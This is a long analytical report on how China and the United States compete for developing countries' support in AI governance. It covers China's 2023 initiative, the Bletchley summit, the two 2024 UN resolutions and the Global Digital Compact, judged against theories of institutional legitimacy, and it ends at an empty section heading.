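# Chinese and American competition for Global South allegiance in AI governance

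## What is being competed for, and how a safety regime can be legitimate

Since 2023 China and the United States have each asked developing countries to back their way of governing and supplying artificial intelligence (AI). China has offered a statement of principles, a UN resolution, training courses, freely downloadable models and, since July 2026, an intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States began with its own UN resolution and aid partnerships, and has since turned to exporting packages of American technology. Officials on both sides promise developing countries a voice in AI, access to it or a share of its benefits.

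Much of this competition is familiar trade and diplomacy. But both governments are also proposing, openly or in effect, who should set the rules for a technology that can do serious damage. A safety regime is the set of rules, bodies and checks, binding or voluntary, meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its legitimacy is a separate matter from how well it works. A legitimate body has a right to make rules that others have reason to accept.

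### The Global South and its weight

The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has no official membership list. The closest is that of the Group of 77, a coalition that 77 developing countries founded in 1964 to negotiate together at the UN on economic questions, and which now has 134 members by its own count. The *Classifications* of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, draw a similar line by region. Their developing group broadly covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand, though each state decides for itself which group it belongs to. The category is very mixed, ranging from rich countries such as Singapore and Qatar to poor ones such as Chad.

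The Group of 77 lists China as a member, but China does not consider itself one, so joint statements go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". China supports the Group politically and has paid into it since 1994. Because China is one of the two powers competing for the Global South's allegiance, it makes sense not to count it among the countries being competed for.

Still, without China, and without Palestine, which is a UN observer and has no vote, the Group has 132 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. That is just over the two-thirds majority the Assembly needs for its most important decisions. The members are not obliged to vote as a bloc. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they create panels and forums and set wording that later documents repeat.

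Votes also count in technical standards, the agreed specifications for building or testing a product. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General convened in October 2023, tracked the output of the main international standards organizations. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that the number of AI standards rose from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, while "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. Whoever defines those terms shapes what counts as a "safe" product in every market that adopts the standard.

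The remaining reasons are economic. Most of the world's people live in these countries, and many of their ministries, banks and hospitals are choosing AI suppliers for the first time. The Advisory Body also pointed out that AI's raw materials, from critical minerals to training data, come from all over the world. Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo mine much of the copper that data centres and power grids need. Models work properly in Hausa or Bengali only if they are trained on text and speech produced by speakers of those languages.

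### What a government can give

"Allegiance" is a strong word for what either power is likely to get. In practice a government can give four different things, and they vary a good deal in cost:

- A vote for a resolution, or a signature on a declaration, costs little and commits the government to little.
- Membership of an organization brings a seat, usually some dues, and a share of responsibility for what the organization does.
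- A purchase can bind more tightly than either, because staff learn one supplier's tools, data sits in that supplier's formats, and switching becomes expensive.
- A shared rule goes deepest. A country that writes another power's testing requirements or technical standards into its own law has changed what companies may do on its territory.

These need not go together. A ministry could run a Chinese model on American chips while its diplomats sign declarations from both Beijing and Washington. Accepting offers from both powers to avoid depending on either is called hedging, and it may be the most sensible policy for a small country. Because countries can hedge, a long list of signatories to one power's declaration is weak evidence that they use its technology or follow its rules.

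### The technology on offer

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, which the industry calls the AI stack. Chips and the data centres that house them are at the bottom. The layers above them are, in order, data, models, security and the applications that a nurse or a tax officer uses. Suppliers can sell one layer or all of them. A company or government that controls a lower layer can often cut off everything above it. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool stops working if the data centre that runs it shuts down.

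A model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or refuse service. Open weights appeal to a government worried about foreign control because nobody abroad can switch off a copy it already holds, though it still needs chips and skilled staff to run that copy. Open weights also carry a safety risk, because users who can modify a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

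Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as the technology improves. Much of the concern about the gravest harms centres on these models. Few countries have companies that can build them, so for most governments in the Global South, frontier safety largely concerns systems built elsewhere. The Advisory Body noted the paradox that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. When the United Nations announced the Advisory Body's report, it warned that AI could affect most people without their having any say in the decisions.

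The usual diplomatic response to that imbalance is capacity-building, which covers training, equipment, finance and advice that help a country use, build or regulate AI itself. The term is broad enough to include both a week's course in one vendor's product and a laboratory where officials can test that product for dangers, but only the laboratory gives the country some means of checking what its supplier tells it.

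### Who was at the table in September 2024

The best-known measure of exclusion comes from the Advisory Body's report, which recorded the governments that had endorsed each of seven interregional AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, and of the G20 (both 2019); the group drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024); a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022); a statement by G7 ministers (2023); and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

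Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 belonged to none and another 44 had joined only one or two. Membership was even more uneven by region.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
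| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

One of the seven items is a G7 statement, so the choice of sample meant that no country outside the G7 could score seven out of seven. The figure of 118 does not have this problem, but it does depend on leaving out the UN's own texts, which are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Advisory Body also did not count a country as a participant merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Signatures are a crude measure of influence because a country can sign a text that others wrote.

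Weakness in AI does not fully explain the gap. According to draft slides on the findings, published by UNCTAD, nine of the top 60 AI nations are among the 118. The Advisory Body also saw the gap affect agendas. The major initiatives relatively rarely covered subjects that mattered to the missing regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

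Excluding countries from a safety regime makes it less fair, but whether it also makes the regime less effective is debatable. If a handful of companies in a few countries build the most dangerous systems, an agreement among those countries could cover most of the danger and would be far easier to reach. The Advisory Body accepted that selectivity was understandable at an early stage, but argued that AI spreads across borders, that incidents can involve several jurisdictions, and that red lines hold only if countries everywhere accept the norm and somebody monitors compliance. This argument seems right for models that anyone can copy, but less obviously so for the few that need a giant data centre.

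The count is a baseline for September 2024 and does not describe any later date. The Advisory Body expected its analysis of the landscape to be out of date within months.

### Where a right to make rules comes from

Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of "legitimacy" in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Votes and signatures are some evidence that people hold this belief, but showing that the belief is justified takes further argument.

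Much of the vocabulary for that argument comes from studies of the European Union, which makes binding rules for many countries without an elected government above them. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) asks why anyone should obey a decision that goes against their own preferences, and finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. The first is input legitimacy, which comes from participation. People have reason to obey a government "by the people" because its decisions express what they want. The second is output legitimacy, which comes from results, since government "for the people" solves problems that they cannot solve alone or through markets.

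Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Decision by consensus has strong input legitimacy, since those who agreed have no grounds to object later, but the search for agreement may block any effective solution. Strength in one also cannot fully make up for weakness in the other, as Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argued of national democracies. He added that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. On that view, a voluntary list of good practices needs very little legitimacy, while a power to halt the training of a model would need a great deal.

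Procedure connects participation to results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt called its quality "throughput" legitimacy and judged it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. She argued that wide participation can partly make up for mediocre results, and good results for thin participation. Good procedure can't make up for weakness in either, but corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure discredits both participation and results.

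All of this presupposes citizens who vote and feel that they belong to one political community. No such citizenry exists worldwide, so Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy as a standard. They also reject the simpler idea that an institution is legitimate whenever states agree to it. Many governments abuse their citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. They give more weight to the consent of democratic states but still consider it insufficient, partly because a weak democracy may have no real choice about joining.

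Under their own standard, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, it must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and its conduct must roughly match its professed aims. It must also give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the terms of its accountability. They compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car dealer who will not let a mechanic look at the car, in which case the buyer may fairly assume the worst.

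Buchanan and Keohane give democracies a special place, which is a problem for any regime that covers the Global South, where many governments are not democratic but the people still live with the consequences. They recognize part of this problem, which is that democratic states tend to be richer, so accountability to them alone could work against the world's poorest people. They propose scrutiny by independent organizations across borders, but this helps only where such organizations can operate and somebody listens to them.

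For judging an AI safety regime, these theories come down to four questions:

1. **Who takes part?** Seats and votes matter, and so does a hand in the agenda and the drafting. An invitation to sign a finished text counts for less.
2. **Who answers to whom?** Accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and some way to impose a cost on failure. Its direction is crucial. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors.
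3. **Is consent free?** The thing to look at is the price of refusing or leaving, and whether a tolerable alternative exists.
4. **Does the regime make AI safer?** The comparison is with what would happen without it, or under a feasible alternative. Cheaper chips and satisfied members do not answer this question.

Buchanan and Keohane treat their substantive conditions as matters of degree. An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them, though the results do not add up to a single score. The ban on persistent violations of basic rights comes closest to a fixed minimum.

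The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a useful test case. It formally does well on participation, since every member government has a seat and the members normally decide by consensus. Its accountability is mixed, because governments can bring one another before its dispute settlement system, but a patient whose access to essential medicines suffers under its intellectual property rules cannot bring a case.

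The problem with relying on states' consent is that it may not be free. For a weak state, joining the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary", because it needs membership to take part effectively in the world economy and must accept many intrusive rules to get it. Buchanan and Keohane cite Richard Steinberg's research on the Uruguay Round trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries' agreement was merely nominal because their alternatives were so unattractive.

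The fourth question is about AI safety, so applying it to the WTO means substituting the WTO's own purpose and asking whether it brings the gains of freer trade to all its members. If its policies consistently shut weaker members out of those gains, that counts against its legitimacy. Even then, Buchanan and Keohane do not conclude that weak states would be better off without such institutions, because they think powerful states generally threaten weak ones less when they dominate an institution than when they act outside any institution.

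## 2023: China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum. The Belt and Road Initiative is China's programme of railways, ports, power plants and data networks abroad. It was then ten years old, and Xi said more than 150 countries had signed cooperation documents under it.

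Xi devoted only two sentences of his 2023 speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, to the AI initiative, in the fifth of eight steps. Other steps included figures, such as 1,000 small livelihood projects and two financing windows of 350 billion yuan each, but the AI initiative had neither a budget nor a timetable.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. China's ambassador then sent it to the UN Secretary-General with a letter dated 23 October 2023. The initiative is one government's statement and has no signatories. About 40 states, mostly from the Global South, joined workshops on it, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but China did not officially disclose the full list. In November 2025 China submitted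 the text to the UN again, this time to a commission, at the beginning of its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

### Why October 2023

The day before Xi's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, as its Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The original rules, issued in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips above a set level of performance. The department added a limit on performance density to stop manufacturers from designing chips to get around the first limit. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China now needed a licence wherever in the world they bought controlled chips. The department also extended chip licensing to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, most of them in the Global South.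 Officials gave military uses as the main reason and also mentioned surveillance that violates human rights.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) points out the one-day gap between the new rules and the initiative. But a day is hardly enough time to draft such a text, and China had raised the grievance in it before the rules made it topical. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, found the same grievance in a Chinese position paper of November 2022 and in a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council, in which China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs.

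The British summit probably explains the date better. Britain had invited governments, including China's, and AI companies to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss frontier models. By publishing first, China arrived with its position on record, having already presented it to many developing countries that were not invited. Xi did not mention the summit, so this explanation is inferred from the timing.

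### What the text would require

The initiative has a preamble and eleven proposals, ten of which open with "we should" and one with "we must". The table shows what seven of its provisions would mean if governments acted on them.

| Provision | For China | For the United States | For a developing country | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sovereignty:** suppliers obey the buyer's laws, and nobody uses AI to interfere in other states | Hold its exporters to local law and stay out of other states' politics | The same | Have laws for suppliers to obey | Yes, in the buyer's courts, if the supplier is within reach |
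| **Equal rights** to develop and use AI, whatever a country's size or social system | Treat all partners alike | Stop sorting countries by political system | Nothing; it gains a claim | No; nobody has a matching duty |
| **No exclusive groups** or technology barriers | Form no such groups of its own | Drop the chip controls | Stay out of blocs aimed at others | No |
| **Testing and risk grading** | Build a testing system | The same | The same, probably with outside help | Only through national law |
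| **Human control** over AI | Hold its developers to it | The same | Little, unless it has developers | Only through national law, which would have to define "control" |
| **Open sharing** of AI technology | Publish models and know-how | Persuade companies to open closed models | Find the chips and staff to use them | No |
| **A UN institution** to govern AI | Support talks about one | Accept talks where developing countries have most of the votes | Take part | No; China promises only to support discussions |

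The sovereignty provision has the most legal potential, especially in the Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*. In both the Chinese and English versions, suppliers should follow the laws of the countries they sell to, but only the Chinese version adds that they should accept those countries' legal jurisdiction. The difference would matter, for example, to a Kenyan hospital whose Chinese supplier had leaked patient records, because a supplier can promise to follow Kenyan law and still refuse to appear in a Kenyan court.

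The provision on technology barriers, by contrast, is stronger in English. In the Chinese text, China objects to "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting the supply chain, so Washington could answer that its motive is security. The English text omits "maliciously" and therefore covers the American chip controls whatever their motive. Governments that work from the English get a weaker promise about Chinese suppliers and a stronger attack on American policy. These differences may just be loose translation.

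Open sharing is hard to reconcile with another of the proposals, that people should be able to review, monitor and trace AI, because developers cannot track downloaded copies. China proposed no exception to open sharing for dangerous models. It was also less open in practice than in its proposals. ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Huang's column, noted that Chinese regulators had recently banned Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

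China wanted decisions on AI governance in a UN institution to rest on wide participation and consensus. Consensus would protect small countries from being outvoted, but it would also let any large country block a rule, the weakness Scharpf saw in it.

### Safety against access

The initiative contains more proposals on safety and ethics than on any other subject. These cover testing, human control, privacy, discrimination, ethical review, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. China also asked major powers to be prudent with military AI.

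The access provisions are fewer but much more pointed. China "opposes" something in four sentences of the English text. One concerns manipulation and interference in other states, one concerns the theft and misuse of personal data, and two concern exclusive groups and technology barriers. None concerns the release of a dangerous model. The text does not specify what the risk levels are, who runs the tests or what happens to a system that fails. On the day of Xi's speech, a foreign ministry spokesperson listed the initiative's five core components in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). They included testing, opposition to exclusive groups and help for developing countries, but not human control.

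Huang took the safety provisions more seriously because they resembled American, British and EU proposals and were more concrete than China's earlier statements on ethics. Huang also noticed that the English text uses "security" where previous statements used "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image, so a model that passes a Chinese *anquan* test has also passed a political test.

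It is harder to tell how far China made safety cooperation depend on access to AI technology. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, concluded in *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* that there would be no substantial cooperation with Washington on AI governance while the Biden administration blocked that access. Yet China attended the Bletchley Park summit while American export controls were in force. At home, Gao Lin, of China's internet regulator, proposed in early November using the initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. Of the routes open in 2023, standards were probably the most likely to give the initiative's safety wording some force.

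On balance, the access provisions matter more than the safety provisions because they identify conduct that China wants stopped, which was widely understood to be that of the United States. The safety provisions describe a system that someone would still have to design.

### Bletchley's guests and their declaration

Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui spoke for China at Bletchley Park on 1 November. A photograph published with Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* shows US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department had just tightened the chip controls, listening to the speech. China and the United States then agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), along with 26 other countries and the European Union.

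Excluding China, eleven of the 28 countries belong to the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They make up about one in twelve of the Group's members. Three are African, and none are from the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

These governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberately or by accident, and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They resolved to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence about them, make risk-based policies at home and support an international research network. None of this is binding, and they accepted that approaches could differ with national circumstances and laws. The declaration is more specific about frontier models than China's initiative,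 but it does not mention chip controls, open-source technology or any equal right to develop AI.

The word "inclusive" occurs six times in the declaration and never in the English text of the initiative, but the declaration's promises of inclusion are weak. The signatories would "endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate", and they welcomed policies that "could help" developing countries build capacity. In the initiative, China called for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, which would give them, at least on paper, a share in decisions as well as benefits.

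On the second day, a smaller group made the more practical plan. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing new frontier models before and after release. Singapore was the only one of the eleven developing countries to take part, and China was absent. Rappler reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the participants "like-minded". There is a reasonable case for keeping the group small, since such tests can touch on national security and the companies were all Western. But it left countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia dependent on the testers' discretion. The participating governments planned to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely and appropriately. They also planned to consider helping developing countries build their own testing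 capacity.

The eleven did get something from the summit. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government promised participating countries representatives on the panel advising a new scientific report on frontier AI. It also recorded a concern that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa.

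China declined to endorse the declaration of the second AI summit, in Seoul in 2024, because it thought the framework left out its own views and those of developing countries, according to *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025). It signed the declaration of the third, in Paris in 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

### The argument over "sovereignty"

Chinese officials used the word "sovereignty" long before they applied it to AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces "Internet sovereignty" to a 2010 Chinese government white paper. In 2023 national sovereignty became a distinct principle of China's AI diplomacy. In July 2026 China extended it to "digital sovereignty" in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). There it defended every country's right to choose AI technologies and products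 without having to take sides.

Put that way, sovereignty means protection against pressure from a stronger state, and few developing countries would object to that. But the word also has a domestic meaning. Decoding China, a glossary of Chinese political terms, describes official usage as treating sovereignty as absolute and human rights as exempt from outside scrutiny.

In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), Yaqiu Wang argues that clauses like the one on obeying local law put state authority over digital services ahead of international human rights standards. If a government orders its AI supplier to help identify demonstrators, the supplier should obey local law under the initiative, and nobody is responsible for telling it to refuse. The text mentions privacy, freedom and the "rights and interests of humanity", but the English version does not contain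 the phrase "human rights", which appears in the Bletchley Declaration that China also accepted.

China's initiative welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals, so *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is wrong to describe it as reserving international cooperation for states. This criticism better fits the 2026 position paper, in which China gives governments the leading role and rejects private governance as a substitute for theirs.

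Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, defended the initiative in the week of the summit. He argued that Britain had invited only a few countries and confined the agenda to misuse and loss of control, while China addressed more themes and encouraged developing countries to take part. The British agenda left out harms that were already occurring. Residents of Cerrillos, in Santiago, were fighting a Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought, and Kenyan workers were labelling training data for less than two dollars an hour.

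The exclusion was real, as the Advisory Body's count confirmed a year later. But the initiative addresses Lehuedé's own examples poorly. It does not cover data workers' pay or data centres' water use, and it treats climate change as a problem for AI to help solve. Chile and Kenya, where these examples come from, both attended the Bletchley summit.

There was also a practical argument against excluding developing countries. Before the summit, Sumaya Nur Adan predicted in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* that doing so would leave room for rival coalitions, and noted that China was courting these countries. Adan cited two earlier agreements led by major economies, one on investment and one on counterfeiting, that seem to have faltered partly because excluded countries distrusted them.

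Developing countries have not simply adopted China's meaning of the word. In *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026), Basu agrees with Wang that Beijing wants to entrench state control. But Basu also finds that many governments use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without endorsing the ideas behind them, and that these governments see value in human rights safeguards.

*Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries* (2025), by the Brazilian law professor Luca Belli, uses a more demanding definition of AI sovereignty, which includes the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. A ministry that is free to choose between a Chinese and an American model, but has nobody who can test either, lacks that capacity. In 2023 China promised in general terms to help countries build it. China made more specific offers later, around the UN resolution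 on capacity-building that it sponsored in 2024 and its 2025 action plan.

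## 2024: An American and a Chinese resolution at the United Nations

In 2024 the competition reached the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. The Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI on 21 March and a Chinese-led one on 1 July. The first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is about making AI safe while spreading its benefits. The second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries to build and use it. Both are non-binding and cover only civilian AI. China and the United States each sponsored the other's resolution.

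### The sponsors

A government sponsors a draft by adding its name before the UN General Assembly decides on it. The Assembly lists 123 sponsors for the American draft and 143 for the Chinese draft, counting each government once.

| | American-led | Chinese-led |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution number | 78/265 | 78/311 |
| Adopted by consensus | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Sponsors named on the draft | 55 | 28 |
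| Sponsors that joined later | 68 | 115 |
| All sponsors | 123 | 143 |
| Sponsors of this resolution only | 19 | 39 |

104 states sponsored both resolutions and 31 sponsored neither. About 85% of the American resolution's sponsors also sponsored the Chinese one, so either list is a weak guide to which country a state sides with.

The states that sponsored only one of the resolutions are more revealing, though not always about AI. The 39 that sponsored only the Chinese text include Cuba, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, all then under American sanctions, but also Ghana, Panama and Rwanda, which were on good terms with Washington. All 39 except Russia and Belarus belong to the Group of 77. Among the 19 that sponsored only the American text, Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay recognized Taiwan and had no diplomatic relations with Beijing. India and the Philippines,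 also among the 19, have territorial disputes with China. These seven states probably declined to sponsor the Chinese text more because of their relations with Beijing than because of anything in it.

Four African countries, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, had their names on both drafts from the start.

Sponsorship shows little about who shaped the wording. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the UN General Assembly in March that her government had engaged with more than 120 countries over several months and received edits from many negotiators, according to the meeting record. By her account, this was a much wider consultation than Britain held before the Bletchley summit.

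After the Assembly adopted the American resolution, Mexico, which had sponsored neither resolution, tried to explain its position on the text. The Assembly's president refused because the Assembly had already moved on to another agenda item. Mexico's delegate replied that she had asked for the floor in time. The official record of the meeting does not include any reservations Mexico had.

### The clauses compared

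| Subject | American-led resolution, March | Chinese-led resolution, July |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rights** | States should stop using, or never start using, AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that put rights at undue risk | States must respect human rights; no call to stop using any system |
| **Safety** | A list of 17 measures, including testing before deployment, reporting of incidents, risk monitoring and human oversight | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; states should weigh risks and counter bias |
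| **Digital divide** | A resolve to bridge it, with funding, technical help and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | The same resolve and the same condition on technology transfer, plus training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres |
| **Business conditions** | Recognition that more collaboration is needed to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" | A direct call on the international community to provide one |
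| **Open-source AI** | Research into its benefits and risks | Consideration of both when scaling up its use |
| **Role of the UN** | It "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | It should have a central, coordinating role in development cooperation |
| **Report from the Secretary-General** | None requested | One on developing countries' difficulties with capacity-building, within existing resources |

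The American text is much stronger on human rights. Under one clause, a government that followed the resolution would have to make its police switch off any face-recognition system that could not be operated lawfully. China sponsored that clause too, though no body is responsible for deciding which systems it covers. In its own resolution, China accepted several references to human rights, a phrase missing from the English text of its Global AI Governance Initiative the year before. It also accepted a warning about the potential risks of open models, whereas the initiative had promoted open sharing without one. Negotiation at the UN seems to have moved China's wording closer to that of other governments on both points.

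The two resolutions differ less on safety than they appear to in the table. The Chinese-led resolution has a narrower subject, and in its preamble the Assembly reaffirms the American-led one, so the 17 measures still stand. Some would matter a great deal if governments carried them out. Incident reporting, for example, would let a hospital in Lusaka warn others about a fault that the developer had missed. But the Assembly only "encourages" states to promote the measures, in line with their own priorities, and sets no level of risk at which anyone should hold back a model.

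Neither resolution mentions catastrophic harm or loss of human control. The March resolution comes closest, with a reference to accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". All 193 member states had a part in the General Assembly's decision, but they agreed on a weaker description of the danger than the 28 countries at Bletchley, which had said that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.

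### Disputed readings

Three claims about the Chinese-led resolution do not fit its text very well.

Razdan's *South China Morning Post* article, *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, reported the adoption as a diplomatic win for Beijing and gave prominence to the call for a non-discriminatory business environment. The American-led resolution already contained almost all of that phrase, but China gained a firmer verb. In March the Assembly recognized a need for collaboration to provide such an environment, and in July it called on the international community to provide it.

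China used that gain on the day of the adoption, when its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu argued that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment and would divide the world's standards and rules for AI, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. The resolution expresses concern about actions "inconsistent with international law" that could hinder AI development, but the United States does not accept that description of its own measures, and the text does not mention investment limits or chip controls.

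Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the resolution's clause giving the UN a "central and coordinating role" is about development cooperation. On AI, the Assembly recognized only that the UN has an important role in capacity-building. It supported developing countries' participation in governance forums without saying that those forums should be at the UN. This was considerably less than the UN institution for governing AI that China had offered to discuss in 2023.

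The third is Basu's description of the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The resolution does not contain the word "sovereignty". The Assembly asked those providing help to respect countries' "national needs, policies and priorities", which is common language in UN texts on development and also appears in the American-led resolution. This language can protect a government's freedom to choose, but it is much milder than the sovereignty provision in China's initiative.

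### What a consensus resolution does

The General Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's budget and organization, but a government that ignores a resolution on AI breaks no treaty and faces no penalty.

Adoption by consensus is also weaker evidence of support than it sounds. On 21 March the president asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the American draft, nobody objected, and it passed without a vote. This shows that no government thought the text bad enough to oppose openly, not that 193 governments want American or Chinese leadership, although Lederer's report treated the two adoptions as a sign of widespread support for it. Sponsorship is better evidence because a government has to act to become a sponsor, but doing so requires almost nothing of it.

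Such a resolution can still give UN staff work to do. In July, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report during its eightieth session, which began in September 2025. Diplomats can also reuse a resolution's wording. China's draft borrowed nearly all of the American definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including a list of eleven stages in an AI system's life from "pre-design" to "decommissioning".

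In the July resolution, the Assembly emphasized that states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in AI, while respecting intellectual property. In September 2025, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a bloc whose leading members are China and Russia, cited the resolution for the claim that all countries have an "equal right to develop and use AI" (translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). A right is a stronger claim than an opportunity, and "equal right" is the language of China's 2023 initiative. Someone who reads only the later declaration would think the UN had endorsed an equal right.

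### Why each power joined the other

The wording of the two drafts made it easy for each country to sponsor the other's. When Thomas-Greenfield introduced the American draft, she said that her government understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer. The Chinese draft used the same condition twice and respected intellectual property, so the United States could sponsor it without having to provide anyone with chips or models. China could sponsor the American draft because it let each country regulate in its own way and promised developing countries help that China also said they should have.

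It would have been awkward for either government to oppose the other's resolution. More than 100 other states, most of them developing countries, had sponsored each text by the time it was adopted. If the United States had voted against capacity-building, it would have supported China's complaint about exclusive clubs. China would have undermined its claim to take safety seriously by voting against safe AI. This is an inference from the two governments' positions, but it fits how little either gave up by agreeing.

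Relations were also somewhat better than the dispute over chips would suggest. Fu called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as more general, and said China was "very appreciative" of the American role. He noted that the two countries' leaders had discussed AI and hoped for closer cooperation. He then demanded that Washington lift its investment restrictions. The two powers could agree more easily on AI in developing countries than on how to treat each other.

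### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, world leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The compact is not a treaty. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on it.

Unlike either resolution, the Compact committed governments to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance, both within the UN and open to every region. Governments also called on standards bodies to develop compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability and human rights.

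Its commitments on capacity-building were weaker. Governments promised to promote partnerships that would give developing countries training and better access to open models, data and computing power. They asked the Secretary-General to develop options for funding this through voluntary contributions, taking account of the High-level Advisory Body's proposal for a global fund. The money would therefore depend on which governments, companies and foundations chose to contribute. Within days, the United States and China each announced programmes of their own.

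### China's plan and its Group of Friends

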